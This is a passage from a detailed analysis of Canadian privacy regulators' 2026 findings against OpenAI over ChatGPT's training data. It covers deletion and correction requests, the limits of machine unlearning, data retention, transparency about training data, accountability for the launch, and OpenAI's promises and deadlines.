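When someone requests deletion, OpenAI blocks the details in the same way and also filters them out of future training runs. It may refuse if it considers the person a public figure, which generally means someone with a Wikipedia page. It tends to refuse if the information is part of their public persona. The regulators did not get enough evidence to judge how well this works.

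The regulators accepted that blocking might be the only workable alternative to correction. They objected mainly to OpenAI doing nothing when it could not verify the link between the person and the information. OpenAI gave no figures on how often that happened.

Blocking can also remove too much. A filter that matched only the name "Anna Novak" would also block answers about a violinist with the same name. OpenAI says it takes shared names into account, but if it does this by not blocking them, people with common names get less protection.

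OpenAI has since added two measures. After a person requests a correction, it can steer ChatGPT to search the web when somebody asks about that person, so that the answer draws on current pages. It can also block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available.

Searching the web should help a politician whose record is well documented. It helps a private person less if the web contains almost nothing about them, and it could make things worse if the false statement is still online. The regulators described the more precise blocking only for public figures.

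The federal regulator concluded that people now have an adequate way to request correction and deletion. It based this conclusion partly on the filtering tool, which should reduce the number of private details that models learn. But the tool cannot prevent every invented statement, and the verification problem that the regulators criticised remains.

### Why OpenAI does not delete people from a trained model

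In their preliminary report, the regulators recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models so that they no longer used information collected without consent, or show why it could not. OpenAI replied that this was not currently feasible.

Its explanation follows from how training works. Each adjustment to the weights depends on all the earlier ones, so by the end of training the influence of the post about Anna is spread across billions of weights and mixed with the influence of all the other text. OpenAI has no record of which text changed which weight, so it cannot look up the post's effect and subtract it.

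*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes what a model learns about someone as statistical associations between a person, a property and a value, such as "Anna Novak", "illness" and "multiple sclerosis". A developer must therefore find out which associations a model has learned before trying to remove any, and deleting the original post does not reveal them.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, warn against treating different operations as if they had the same result. Applied to OpenAI, three matter most:

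| Operation | What OpenAI would change | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a source text | Its stored copy of the page | What the model has already learned, and copies elsewhere |
| Blocking an answer | The filters around the model | The stored page and the model's weights |
| Changing the model | The weights | The stored page, and traces of the information in the weights |

The survey also gives a strict standard for successful forgetting. It compares the altered model with one trained from scratch, by the same procedure, on everything except the data to be forgotten. Because training involves chance, the two models' weights need not be identical, but they must have the same probability distribution. A model that only refuses to answer questions about the forgotten data does not meet this standard.

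### How close researchers have come to real deletion

OpenAI told the regulators that its models "do not contain or store copies" of the information they learned from. This is too strong as a general statement, although models do not keep documents as files. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter novel from a model made by Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. They recovered only about 4% of it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and most of their attempts with other books also fell far short of the full text.

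These results do not show that a model would memorize a single forum post, because a famous novel appears on the web many times. Staufer notes that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits how well the models can reconstruct details unique to one person. Anna's obscurity makes it less likely that a model could reproduce details about her, but does not rule it out.

Removing private details from a model has proved difficult even in favourable conditions. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, Canadian postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They then tried five methods of removing some of these details. In one case, the model usually answered direct questions with nonsense, but the researchers still recovered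 up to 97% of the seemingly removed postcodes using access to the model's internals.

That is the worst result, and it came from a model deliberately made to memorise, using a kind of access that ChatGPT's users do not have. Hiding the information may be enough for someone worried about a curious neighbour. But the experiment shows why a regulator cannot confirm deletion by asking a chatbot questions. The regulator would need access to the model itself, which OpenAI had refused.

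*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 methods for making a model forget information, mainly using personal details from about 500,000 Enron emails. Most methods mainly changed the last stages of the model's processing and left traces of the details in earlier stages. Even with the researchers' own improvements, about 30% of the details could be recovered after further training. The paper also notes that developers rarely know where all the private information is, because it is scattered through the training data.

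Both studies used retraining without the data as the ideal but described it as impractical for each request. This research supports OpenAI's claim that it cannot reliably untrain a model. It also means that blocking hides information, and that calling it deletion would mislead people who ask for their data to be deleted.

In practice, a developer removes someone's information by training the next model without it and retiring the old one. That can be a long wait, since OpenAI retired GPT-4 a little over two years after its release. Retiring a model helps only if OpenAI has masked or filtered out the person's details by then. The regulators did not report whether OpenAI destroyed the old weights. A model trained without the information could still retrieve it through web search.

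Some answers about people may not depend on any text about them. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested GPT-4o on ordinary EU residents. The model gave 11 of 50 personal features, including gender, hair colour and languages, with at least 60% accuracy. A model can often guess these features from a name alone, so deleting every page about a person would not stop the guesses. Even so, 72% of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names.

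### Anna Novak's options after a false answer

Suppose that when the Vancouver property company asked ChatGPT about Anna, ChatGPT wrongly said that a landlord had evicted her. An employee mentions this when turning her down.

Her own account export will not help, because the answer is in the company's chat. She needs the employee to share a link to it or at least a copy. If the company refuses, she can still write to OpenAI, but she will have little evidence of what ChatGPT produced.

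If ChatGPT generates a claim that a woman was evicted, she could ask OpenAI whether the claim came from its training data. OpenAI will probably tell her only that her name appears in the data, unless the claim appears next to her email address or telephone number. If ChatGPT made up the eviction, the claim has no source in the data.

She then requests a correction. She has to prove that she is the Anna Novak in the answer and that something never happened. A letter from her previous landlord might prove both.

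OpenAI next tests whether the model repeats the claim. ChatGPT's answers vary, so a few tests could miss it. If the false eviction claim appeared in 5% of answers, ten independent attempts would all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The regulators did not report how many attempts OpenAI makes, or whether it accepts a saved chat as sufficient proof.

If she succeeds, OpenAI may fine-tune the model, make ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about her, or block her name. For a private person, blocking is probably the safest result, since she loses little if ChatGPT says nothing about her. She should also ask for deletion, so that OpenAI filters her details out of future training. She has to tell the property company herself that the answer was false, since none of these steps will correct what it has already read.

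If OpenAI refuses, she can complain to a privacy regulator. In Quebec, she could use the province's procedure for disputes over access and correction. Somebody else will probably have the flat before either process is finished.

### How long OpenAI keeps data

OpenAI released ChatGPT before it had a formal policy on keeping and deleting personal information, and was still working on one while the regulators gathered evidence. It did have rules for some kinds of data:

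| Data | How long OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|
| Account information and chats, after a user deleted the account or turned off chat history | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for purposes such as fraud prevention and legal duties |
| Conversations used for training | Up to three years, after filtering them and separating them from accounts |
| Raw text from websites | No fixed period: "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models" |

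OpenAI said it keeps the raw web text because its researchers need the same data to repeat a training run with different settings, examine how the data affected the results, and improve their filters. Improving the filters can also help protect privacy, since OpenAI can apply a better masking tool to old pages only if it still has them.

The regulators were more concerned about what else the archive contains. OpenAI removes pirated material, adult sites and people-search sites only after collecting them, so the raw data may include all three. It probably also includes pages that their authors have since corrected or deleted. An archive of this size is attractive to hackers, and the harm from a breach would grow with the amount of sensitive or outdated information in it. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had broken the retention rules they enforce.

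OpenAI has since adopted a formal retention and deletion policy, and a schedule that sets how long it keeps customers' data. For training data, it uses criteria instead of fixed periods. When it no longer needs a dataset for active training or for reproducing results, it retires the dataset and stops using it to develop models. It then keeps the data as a historical benchmark, for example to show that past research was valid. The raw data goes into a locked archive that only a small group of employees can open.

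The federal regulator accepted that this may be reasonable for future datasets that OpenAI collects lawfully, on four conditions. OpenAI must:

- prevent anyone from using retired data to develop models;
- separate the data as soon as it is no longer needed for that purpose;
- continue to respect people's rights over any personal information in it;
- regularly reconsider whether to keep each dataset.

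OpenAI agreed to these conditions, and the federal regulator classed the issue as conditionally resolved. The result is generous to OpenAI because the arrangement has no final deletion date, so a dataset kept to prove that old research was valid could stay in the archive indefinitely. PIPEDA recommends that businesses set minimum and maximum retention periods, and the regulators had asked OpenAI to include periods for its training datasets and raw data.

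The promise also does not cover the web data OpenAI collected for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It applies to future datasets "collected lawfully", and the regulators found that OpenAI had collected this data unlawfully. They did not explain what should happen to it. In British Columbia and Alberta, where the regulators consider that OpenAI cannot obtain valid consent for scraped text, even a new web dataset would apparently not qualify.

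Quebec's CAI accepted that OpenAI now has a formal policy, which it previously lacked, but still found a breach. Under section 23 of the Quebec Act, a business must destroy or anonymise personal information once it has achieved the purposes for which it collected or used the information. OpenAI argued that keeping training data served the purpose it had disclosed to users. The CAI replied that OpenAI had not specifically told users about the historical archive, and that providing retention periods on request was not enough.

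The CAI therefore classed retention as unresolved and recommended that OpenAI either tell ChatGPT users specifically about the archive, or destroy or anonymise the information once its purposes are fulfilled. The summary table in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's backgrounder lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, though it mentions the CAI's separate recommendations on retention.

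A notice to ChatGPT users would not reach people like Anna, whose information came from a website. Only destroying or anonymising the information would help them. Masking names might not be enough to anonymise the text, since other details can identify someone. The raw pages in OpenAI's archive also still contain the names.

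## Openness about training data and responsibility for the launch

The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had told the public too little about its training data. A person who wants OpenAI to delete an old forum post must first suspect that the company has a copy, which depends largely on what OpenAI discloses. Quebec's CAI made no finding on openness because the Quebec Act defines the duty differently, but it encouraged OpenAI to follow the other regulators' recommendations. All four regulators found that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without taking proper responsibility for the personal information it held.

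### What people could find out

| Date | What OpenAI published | What a reader could learn about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Privacy policy in English | Nothing. OpenAI discussed only users' information, and only for providing the service |
| March 2023 | Technical report on GPT-4 | OpenAI used public data, "such as internet data", and licensed data |
| June 2023 | Privacy policy with a link to a help article | One sentence naming three sources: public information on the internet, licensed information, and what users and human trainers provide |
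| May 2024 | Privacy policy in French | French speakers could read the policy for the first time |

The sentence in the help article was accurate but very general. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners pointed out that readers might not realise it covered posts by or about them on a blog or forum many years earlier. The article was not originally available in French, and OpenAI agreed to translate the relevant help pages only after seeing the preliminary report.

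Technical readers learned little more from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which withheld the model's size, the computing power used and how OpenAI had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Safety can be a good reason to withhold details of how to build a powerful model, but it is hard to see how telling people that the training text included forums would be dangerous.

OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how much to publish. However, it later refused to let the privacy regulators examine its systems.

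### The 2023 principles for generative AI

The regulators compared OpenAI's publications with guidance that Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities issued in December 2023, during the investigation. The guidance, *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2023), says developers should publish documentation about their training datasets, including the sources, the legal authority for collecting and using the data, any licence restrictions, and how they filtered it. Developers should also tell people what personal information they collect and why, in language the intended readers can understand.

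The principles are not law. The authorities wrote that many of them restate legal duties, but that they do not bind any particular investigation. The principles also appeared a year after ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not have consulted them before the launch. The statutes therefore have to justify the finding against OpenAI. They easily justify it for the first privacy policy, because a company is not open about its practices if it omits that it trains its models on personal information.

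In one of the principles, the privacy authorities treat an inference about an identifiable person, including a chatbot's output, as a collection of personal information. This weakens an argument OpenAI could make in British Columbia, that it never "collected" a false statement its own model invented, though a court would not have to agree with the authorities.

### How much detail is enough?

OpenAI defended its brief descriptions by saying that they matched what other developers of leading models published. It argued that requiring more detail would place an undue burden on companies, contrary to the statutes' balance between privacy and business needs. It also said that the extra detail would hardly help individuals exercise their rights.

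The first claim is true. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes everything OpenAI, Google and Mistral disclosed about training data in the documents released with three recent models. OpenAI's description of GPT-5's data is one sentence, much like the one from 2023, and the other two are short paragraphs. But a common practice can still be unlawful, and OpenAI could hardly disclaim responsibility for the industry's standard after claiming, in an explainer on its technology, to have led the field in transparency about training (OpenAI, 2024).

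The burden depends on what OpenAI has to publish. It already sorted websites by category to decide which to exclude, so it could have added the words "forums" and "blogs" to a help page with almost no effort. Maintaining a list of every website would take much more work.

OpenAI's strongest argument is the one about individuals. Even with a complete list of websites, Anna Novak could not tell whether the training data includes her neighbour's post about her multiple sclerosis, and she would have no reason to look up the forum where it was posted. Open Future, which wants more disclosure, concedes that published summaries may not show people whether a company used their data.

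Naming the categories is enough for people who wrote posts themselves. They know where they posted, so a plain statement that OpenAI collects forum posts could prompt them to delete an old one before the next crawl. A list of websites would be more useful to regulators and researchers. For example, the CAI's test for consent depends on what each website told its users, and outsiders cannot check that without knowing which websites OpenAI collected from.

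The federal regulator agreed that OpenAI did not have to disclose every source, but required a "comprehensive and sufficiently detailed overview" of the main categories of content used in pre-training and fine-tuning, in a form that people can generally understand. This is a sensible reading of a duty owed to the public, since most people would never read a list of millions of web addresses.

The federal regulator's finding on openness is harder to reconcile with its decision on consent. In that decision, it accepted that people now expect companies to train models on public web pages. In its discussion of openness, it wrote that such expectations depend on how transparent developers are, but found OpenAI's description of its training data still inadequate. If people had learned what to expect, they must have learned it mostly from sources other than OpenAI. The regulator did count OpenAI's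 promises of better information towards its decision on consent, but that information could only reach people in future.

### The comparison with European law

The federal regulator wrote that its approach "appears to align" with the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the Act's explanatory text, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed".

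The two standards share that principle, but European law demands more specific information. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must provide:

- the names of large public datasets;
- the names of the developer's crawlers, and the period over which it collected data;
- a summary of the most relevant website domains, which for a large company means the top 10% by amount of content scraped.

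The Commission asks for less detail about licensed data, to protect trade secrets. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Canadian federal regulator did not ask for names and cannot fine OpenAI for a poor overview.

OpenAI has since published European summaries for several models. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, three months after the model's release and four days before the EU began to enforce the rule. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers OpenAI's next flagship, is dated the day before that model's release. In both, the company names Common Crawl and GPTBot and reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The template calls for domain names, but OpenAI gives only types of website, such as legal resources and "community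 and general-interest sites".

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, scored the GPT-5.5 summary at 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. The scores reflect the group's own method, but readers can check for themselves that the summary omits the domain names. The group's *GPAI Training Transparency* also notes that the EU's AI Office is looking into whether developers' summaries comply.

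OpenAI now fills in a longer form in Europe than the one Canada's federal regulator wanted, which weakens the company's argument about the burden. But this does not show that a full list of domains would be easy to produce, since OpenAI has not published one.

### What OpenAI tells readers now

OpenAI promised the Canadian regulators that it would expand its help article by early August 2026 and add similar language to a blog post for Canadians. It had changed the article by July. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* now says that the company may use what readers write in public discussion forums, blogs and other public posts for training.

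The change is small but useful. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI mentioned only information that was "freely and openly accessible on the internet" and said it did not intentionally collect personal information for training. OpenAI has removed that second statement and now says it takes steps to reduce the processing of such information. The new wording is closer to the regulators' finding that the collection was more than incidental, although OpenAI still uses the word "incidentally".

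The help article is clearer to an ordinary reader than the European summaries, in which OpenAI never uses the word "forum", but the summaries are more informative about the age of the data. OpenAI says data collection for GPT-6 Astra began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so someone else must have gathered the earliest pages. That start date is early enough for the data to include the web archive's 2013 copy of the post about Anna.

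The article could still mislead Canadian readers about the law. In it, OpenAI says it relies on "legitimate interests under privacy laws like the GDPR", the EU's data protection law. OpenAI does not mention that PIPEDA offers no such ground, or that the federal regulator accepted its later practices only on the basis of implied consent.

### Answers that OpenAI cannot explain

The 2023 principles also call on developers to make their systems traceable and explainable. A developer should be able to give a complete account of how the system works and explain why it produced a particular output. If the developer believes it cannot explain outputs, it should tell users so that they can decide whether the tool suits their purpose.

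The regulators noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described ChatGPT as a "black box". They took this to mean that even its creators do not know precisely why the model behaves as it does. OpenAI had mentioned this limitation in research papers, but the regulators believed the company had not made it clear enough to users.

If the property company asks ChatGPT about Anna and the answer is that a landlord evicted her, OpenAI may be unable to work out why the model produced that statement. If the property company knew this, it might phone the landlord before turning her down.

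The legal basis for this part of the finding is weak. The duty of openness concerns how a business manages personal information, and the regulators did not explain which words in the statutes extend it to the inner workings of a model. They also accepted that the problem was technical and expected better methods to emerge. Nevertheless, telling users about a known limitation is a modest demand, closely related to the duty of accuracy.

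The regulators recommended that OpenAI publish plain information about the limits of explainability within six months. OpenAI did not specifically promise to do so. In the updated help article, OpenAI explains that a model consists of numerical weights and that its answers vary, but does not say that the company may be unable to explain a particular answer.

### What the law required before the launch

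Under all four laws, a business is responsible for the personal information under its control. It must put somebody in charge of compliance and adopt policies and practices that enable it to comply. None of the provisions the regulators cited expressly requires a business to assess a product before releasing it.

The duty applied even before the launch because OpenAI already controlled the training data. It needed a rule on how long to keep the scraped pages as soon as it had them. It also needed to know whether its model was accurate enough about people before letting the public ask about them.

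The regulators found that OpenAI had done neither and had instead corrected systemic errors as they came to light. They added that OpenAI had "indiscriminately" collected the personal information of millions of people in Canada. They did not explain how they arrived at that number and never saw the data, but the number is plausible given how much of the web OpenAI copied.

OpenAI pointed out that it had appointed an external privacy officer, set up complaint and security procedures, and built safeguards into its models. It also had a team responsible for governance, risk and compliance, and a network of outside experts who probe its models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). The regulators called these steps in the right direction. But OpenAI created the compliance team during the investigation and announced the expert network in September 2023, so neither is evidence that it took care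 before the launch.

### What OpenAI knew

The regulators' main evidence that OpenAI knew of the risks is an interview published in March 2023, in which a cofounder said the company's biggest concern before the launch had been factuality, because the model tended to fabricate things. OpenAI reasoned that other language models were already available, and that ChatGPT would be acceptable if it was better than those. It launched ChatGPT after checking that it seemed somewhat more factual and safe, "according to our limited evaluations".

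OpenAI did not dispute the quotation but argued that the regulators should not base a finding about accountability on it. A remark to a journalist months after an event is weaker evidence than an internal document from the time. But the speaker was in a position to know, the admission was against the company's interest, and reporting from the day of the launch supports it. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported that OpenAI wanted people to try the demo and say what did not work. John Schulman of OpenAI said the company might let ChatGPT look up information on the web within a few months. Teven Le Scao, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, predicted that training on human feedback would not solve the factuality problem.

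Dufresne was right about "known privacy issues" at the launch as far as accuracy is concerned, because false statements about people are a privacy issue under Canadian law. The quotation is weaker evidence about other risks, because the cofounder didn't mention scraping, consent or retention. The evidence is better for GPT-4, because OpenAI listed privacy among the risks it foresaw in the technical report it published at the release. OpenAI had also asked outside experts to test that model for dangers, which counts in its favour.

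### Was it reasonable to release first and fix later?

A serious argument for OpenAI's approach is that a chatbot answering questions on any subject can fail in more ways than a company can anticipate, and millions of users will find faults that an internal team would miss. According to the cofounder, OpenAI also did some testing and thought its product was better than what people could already use.

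But being better than other models is a low standard if all of them invent things about people. The errors also often harmed people who had not agreed to try the product, such as the American law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused.

OpenAI could also have run a cheap test to estimate how often the model made false statements about people. It could have asked the model about several hundred volunteers and public figures and checked 400 of the resulting statements. If about 20% were false, the margin of error would have been roughly four percentage points. The test would not have caught every kind of false accusation, but it would have given OpenAI an error rate to publish with its warning.

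The evidence supports the finding that OpenAI launched ChatGPT before doing the necessary work on accuracy and retention. The broader finding on accountability adds less than it seems to, because the regulators inferred much of it from the breaches they had already found. By that reasoning, almost any company that broke several privacy rules would also have failed to be accountable.

### Checks on future releases

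The federal regulator and the CAI consider the accountability problem conditionally resolved. The federal regulator based this conclusion on the filtering tool, the new retention policy, better handling of individual requests, web search, and new tests of accuracy about individuals. These measures address the gaps the regulators found, but they do not include a promise to finish a privacy assessment before each new model goes on sale.

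In their 2023 principles, the privacy authorities called for privacy impact assessments, which examine a system's risks to people and how to reduce them, and for independent audits of whether a system is reliable and complies with privacy law. They also encouraged developers to let data protection authorities carry out audits themselves. In their accountability recommendations to OpenAI, the regulators asked for better governance, policies and staff training, but did not specifically mention an impact assessment or an audit.

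OpenAI says in its help article that it has completed a data protection impact assessment for its use of training data. It said the same in April 2025, so the assessment was complete by then, but it gives no date for the assessment and does not publish the results. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI did the assessment before ChatGPT's launch or in response to the investigations that followed.

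## What each regulator concluded and what OpenAI promised

By the time the four regulators published their findings, OpenAI had retired both models they had investigated and changed many of the practices they objected to. The regulators largely agreed about how the company had broken the law, but disagreed about whether its changes were a sufficient remedy.

| Issue | Federal | Quebec | British Columbia | Alberta |
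|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose: web and licensed data | Conditionally resolved | Conditionally resolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 1. Purpose: users' conversations | Not well-founded | Not well-founded | Not well-founded | Not well-founded |
| 2. Consent: web data | Conditionally resolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 2. Consent: users' conversations | Conditionally resolved | Unresolved (notice to people without an account, and the default setting) | Unresolved | Unresolved |
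| 2. Consent: ChatGPT's answers | Conditionally resolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 3. Openness | Conditionally resolved | No finding | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 4. Accuracy | Conditionally resolved | No finding | Unresolved (only for decisions about people and disclosure to organisations) | Unresolved |
| 5. Individual rights | Conditionally resolved | Conditionally resolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
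| 6. Retention | Conditionally resolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 7. Accountability | Conditionally resolved | Conditionally resolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

British Columbia and Alberta each gave one result for the whole complaint, "well-founded and unresolved". In the table, that result appears in their columns for every issue on which they found a breach. Their reason was consent, so "unresolved" beside retention, for example, does not mean they examined and rejected OpenAI's new retention policy.

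"Well-founded" means the regulator found that the company broke the law, and "not well-founded" means it found no breach. A well-founded issue is "conditionally resolved" if the regulator accepts the company's changes and promises as a remedy, provided the company carries them out, and "unresolved" if the regulator does not consider them enough. Where Quebec's CAI made no finding, it neither cleared OpenAI nor found against it.

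These labels are not orders, and OpenAI had no legal duty to follow the regulators' recommendations.

### What the regulators can do next

The federal regulator has the weakest powers of the four. It cannot order a company to change its practices, or fine it for breaches like these. It can apply to the Federal Court, which can order changes and award damages. It usually has one year from the findings to apply, so until May 2027 in this case. The last of OpenAI's dated promises fell due in November 2026, so the regulator should know by that deadline whether the company has kept them.

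A court case would be risky for the regulator because the judge would consider the evidence from scratch instead of reviewing the findings. OpenAI could dispute anything the regulators inferred without seeing its training data.

The federal regulator sometimes accepts promises without making any finding. In its *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), published on 3 December, Meta agreed to make "reasonable efforts" to improve how people recover hacked or disabled accounts. The regulator paused its investigation and will drop it if Meta keeps its promises. If Meta doesn't, the regulator must give it written notice and 30 days to fix the problem before resuming. OpenAI's promises, by contrast, came with a public finding that it had broken the law.

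British Columbia's and Alberta's regulators can order a company to stop collecting or using personal information unlawfully, and to destroy what it has already collected. Together with the CAI, they issued such orders against Clearview in 2021, after it rejected their recommendations. They have not issued any against OpenAI, although they consider that it is still breaking the law.

They concluded that OpenAI cannot obtain consent for scraped text, so an order to stop using such text without consent could have forced the company to withdraw ChatGPT from both provinces. Their restraint is understandable, but it limits individuals' ability to sue. Both Acts let people sue for harm caused by a breach only after an order is final or a court has convicted the company of an offence.

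The CAI can make orders too, and it is the only one of the four that can impose a large financial penalty itself. The maximum is C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A Quebec court can impose larger fines after a prosecution. The CAI has said OpenAI's response to the recommendations will influence whether it investigates further or issues orders, but it has not announced any plan to seek a penalty.

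### Why OpenAI paid no fine

OpenAI avoided fines and other penalties, Swift (2026) reported on the day of the findings in *OpenAI violated Canada privacy laws in ChatGPT initial training, regulators say*. The regulators chose to make recommendations instead because OpenAI had cooperated and made changes, White explains in *Probe finds ChatGPT's model training violated Canada's federal, provincial privacy laws*, an article for an association of privacy professionals.

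This explanation is incomplete, because three of the four regulators could not have fined OpenAI anyway. The federal regulator has no such power, and in British Columbia and Alberta only a court can impose a fine, after a prosecution. The maximum fine for an organisation in either province is C$100,000, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

OpenAI's cooperation could have made a real difference only in Quebec, where timing may also have helped the company. Quebec's financial penalties took effect on 22 September 2023, after OpenAI had trained and released both models, so the CAI would have had difficulty penalising the original data collection. It could still have considered OpenAI's later use of the data and its default setting for conversations.

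According to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*, Dufresne said that OpenAI had engaged in good faith throughout the investigation. That seems fair about the negotiations, in which the company explained its new safeguards and agreed to do more, but it is generous about the evidence-gathering, because OpenAI refused to let investigators examine its systems.

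### What the regulators asked for and what they accepted

The regulators made ten joint recommendations in their preliminary report. OpenAI disagreed with the findings and argued that its existing practices, including its newest safeguards, already dealt with the recommendations. After further talks, it made additional promises, which in several places fall well short of what the regulators asked for.

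| Subject | What the regulators recommended | What OpenAI did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, such as social media and forums | Mask private people's identifying details after collecting the pages |
| Sensitive information in chats | Display a permanent, conspicuous notice in ChatGPT | Show people without an account a notice before their first message, and repeat the advice in a blog post |
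| Consent | Plan how to obtain valid consent, which should generally be express for sensitive information | No promise to seek express consent |
| Future training | Use only personal information for which people have validly consented | Retire the two old models and not build new ones on them |
| Accuracy | Measure how accurate ChatGPT is about people, display the result, and systematically link to sources | New accuracy tests, a web search feature, and a link to a help article |
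| Account data | Make exports easy to use and explain how to challenge them | Agreed |

The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners acknowledge that OpenAI's promises "vary in many respects" from the recommendations. They say they judged each promise by whether it met the recommendation's intention. The federal regulator decided that the promises sufficiently met those intentions.

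That is a reasonable way to negotiate. It works well for account data, where OpenAI agreed to almost everything, but it is less convincing for accuracy, where the regulators wanted users to see a reliability figure while using ChatGPT. OpenAI meets the recommendation on future training only if implied consent is valid. The federal regulator accepted that it is, but the British Columbia and Alberta regulators did not.

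The settlement also gave the regulators less control than their recommendations would have, because it contained a fixed list of promises. Under the recommendations, OpenAI would have submitted plans for limiting data collection, obtaining consent and several other matters, and the regulators would have decided whether to accept its measures and deadlines.

None of OpenAI's dated promises covers its filtering tool, the most important safeguard, because the company described the tool as something it already used. OpenAI agreed to send the regulators quarterly reports, with supporting evidence, until it had met all its promises. Under that wording, it does not have to report how many names the tool misses, and it can stop reporting once it has finished the other tasks. The federal regulator says it will keep monitoring the company, but the regulator's decision depends heavily on the filter,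 so it would have been better to obtain a promise of regular test results.

### The promises and their deadlines

OpenAI's deadlines ran from publication on 6 May 2026, and all of them have passed.

| Promise | Deadline | What OpenAI has done |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and promote a blog post for Canadians, in English and French | 6 May 2026 | Published a post that day |
| Explain its training sources more fully in a help article | 6 August 2026 | Expanded the article by July |
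| Show people without an account a notice about training before their first message | 6 August 2026 | Unclear |
| Make data exports clearer and explain how to challenge them | 6 November 2026 | Added a clearer viewer; unclear whether it explains challenges |
| Report to the regulators on the protection of retired datasets | 6 November 2026 | Unclear |
| Test a safeguard for public figures' minor relatives | 6 November 2026 | Unclear |
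| Send quarterly reports | Every three months until it has met the other promises | Unclear |

OpenAI could have met several of the commitments marked "unclear" on time without the public knowing, because it promised to send its reports to the regulators, not to publish them.

OpenAI promised to publish a blog post, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes as bilingual, and to promote it in the Canadian media. The post was supposed to tell readers that OpenAI may review their conversations and train on them, advise them not to share sensitive information, and list the kinds of content used for training. It is very probably the post listed in Spoiled Lunch's *How ChatGPT learns about the world while protecting privacy* (2026), a news aggregator entry dated the same day as the findings.

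**The notice for people without an account.** This promise should be the easiest to check, because anyone in Canada can open ChatGPT without logging in and see what appears before they type. OpenAI made a related change soon after the findings. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, the privacy policy of 18 May told signed-out users that they could refuse training through ChatGPT's settings as well as through a link on the website. That helps people who already know about the training, but it doesn't replace a notice that tells people about it before they type.

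**Data exports.** OpenAI appears to have kept the format part of its export promise by adding the viewer, but its help page does not cover challenges.

OpenAI promised to confirm that strong controls prevent its staff from using retired datasets to develop models. Its report should give the regulators some evidence against which to check the company's account. But the promise covers only future datasets, so OpenAI could keep it without showing what has happened to the older ones.

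**Children related to public figures.** OpenAI promised to test a safeguard that would make its models refuse to give the name or date of birth of a public figure's minor relative who is not a public figure, even when a current web page contains it. Without the safeguard, ChatGPT could use web search to find a newspaper article that names a politician's ten-year-old nephew, and repeat the name. The filtering tool would not prevent this.

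The safeguard would be useful but very narrow. It would not cover the name of a child's school or details of the child's health, or protect children whose parents are not public figures. OpenAI promised only to test it and did not commit to introducing it if the test went well. The promise also does not address the regulators' concern that OpenAI collected text from children's websites.

The federal regulator counted OpenAI's retirement of the two old models towards the remedy, reasoning that it ended the excessive use of personal information in those models. But OpenAI had retired them long before the findings, and probably would have done so without any investigation because it already had newer models to replace them.

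The regulators also differ in how confidently they describe OpenAI's changes. In its summary, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada states as fact that the company has retired the models and built its current ones with the new safeguards. OIPC Alberta published nearly the same summary, but wrote that OpenAI "has indicated" it had done this. Alberta's wording is better because the regulators were relying on what the company had told them.

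### How OpenAI responded in public

OpenAI was more conciliatory in public than in its submissions to the regulators. It had told them that it disagreed with their findings, but its remarks in paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026) do not challenge those findings. In that story, its spokesperson Shane Bauer referred to "a collaborative process with the commissioners" and said that the company cared deeply about its users' privacy.

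That makes commercial sense because OpenAI had no fine or order to challenge, and most of its promises were inexpensive. Keeping its disagreement on the record also left it free to defend its practices if a regulator or user takes it to court.

Much of the news coverage also mentioned the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which was outside this investigation. Dufresne said the shooting raised "a separate issue" about when companies should warn the authorities. British Columbia's regulator is investigating OpenAI's role separately, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review an order for documents.

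### What lawyers and academics made of the result

White called the joint findings arguably Canada's most significant enforcement action on AI so far. Law firms mostly treated them as a warning to their clients. Goodmans' *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings and Guidance on OpenAI Privacy Compliance* lists vague notices, missing consent and scraping without adequate safeguards among the practices that could now bring other companies under scrutiny.

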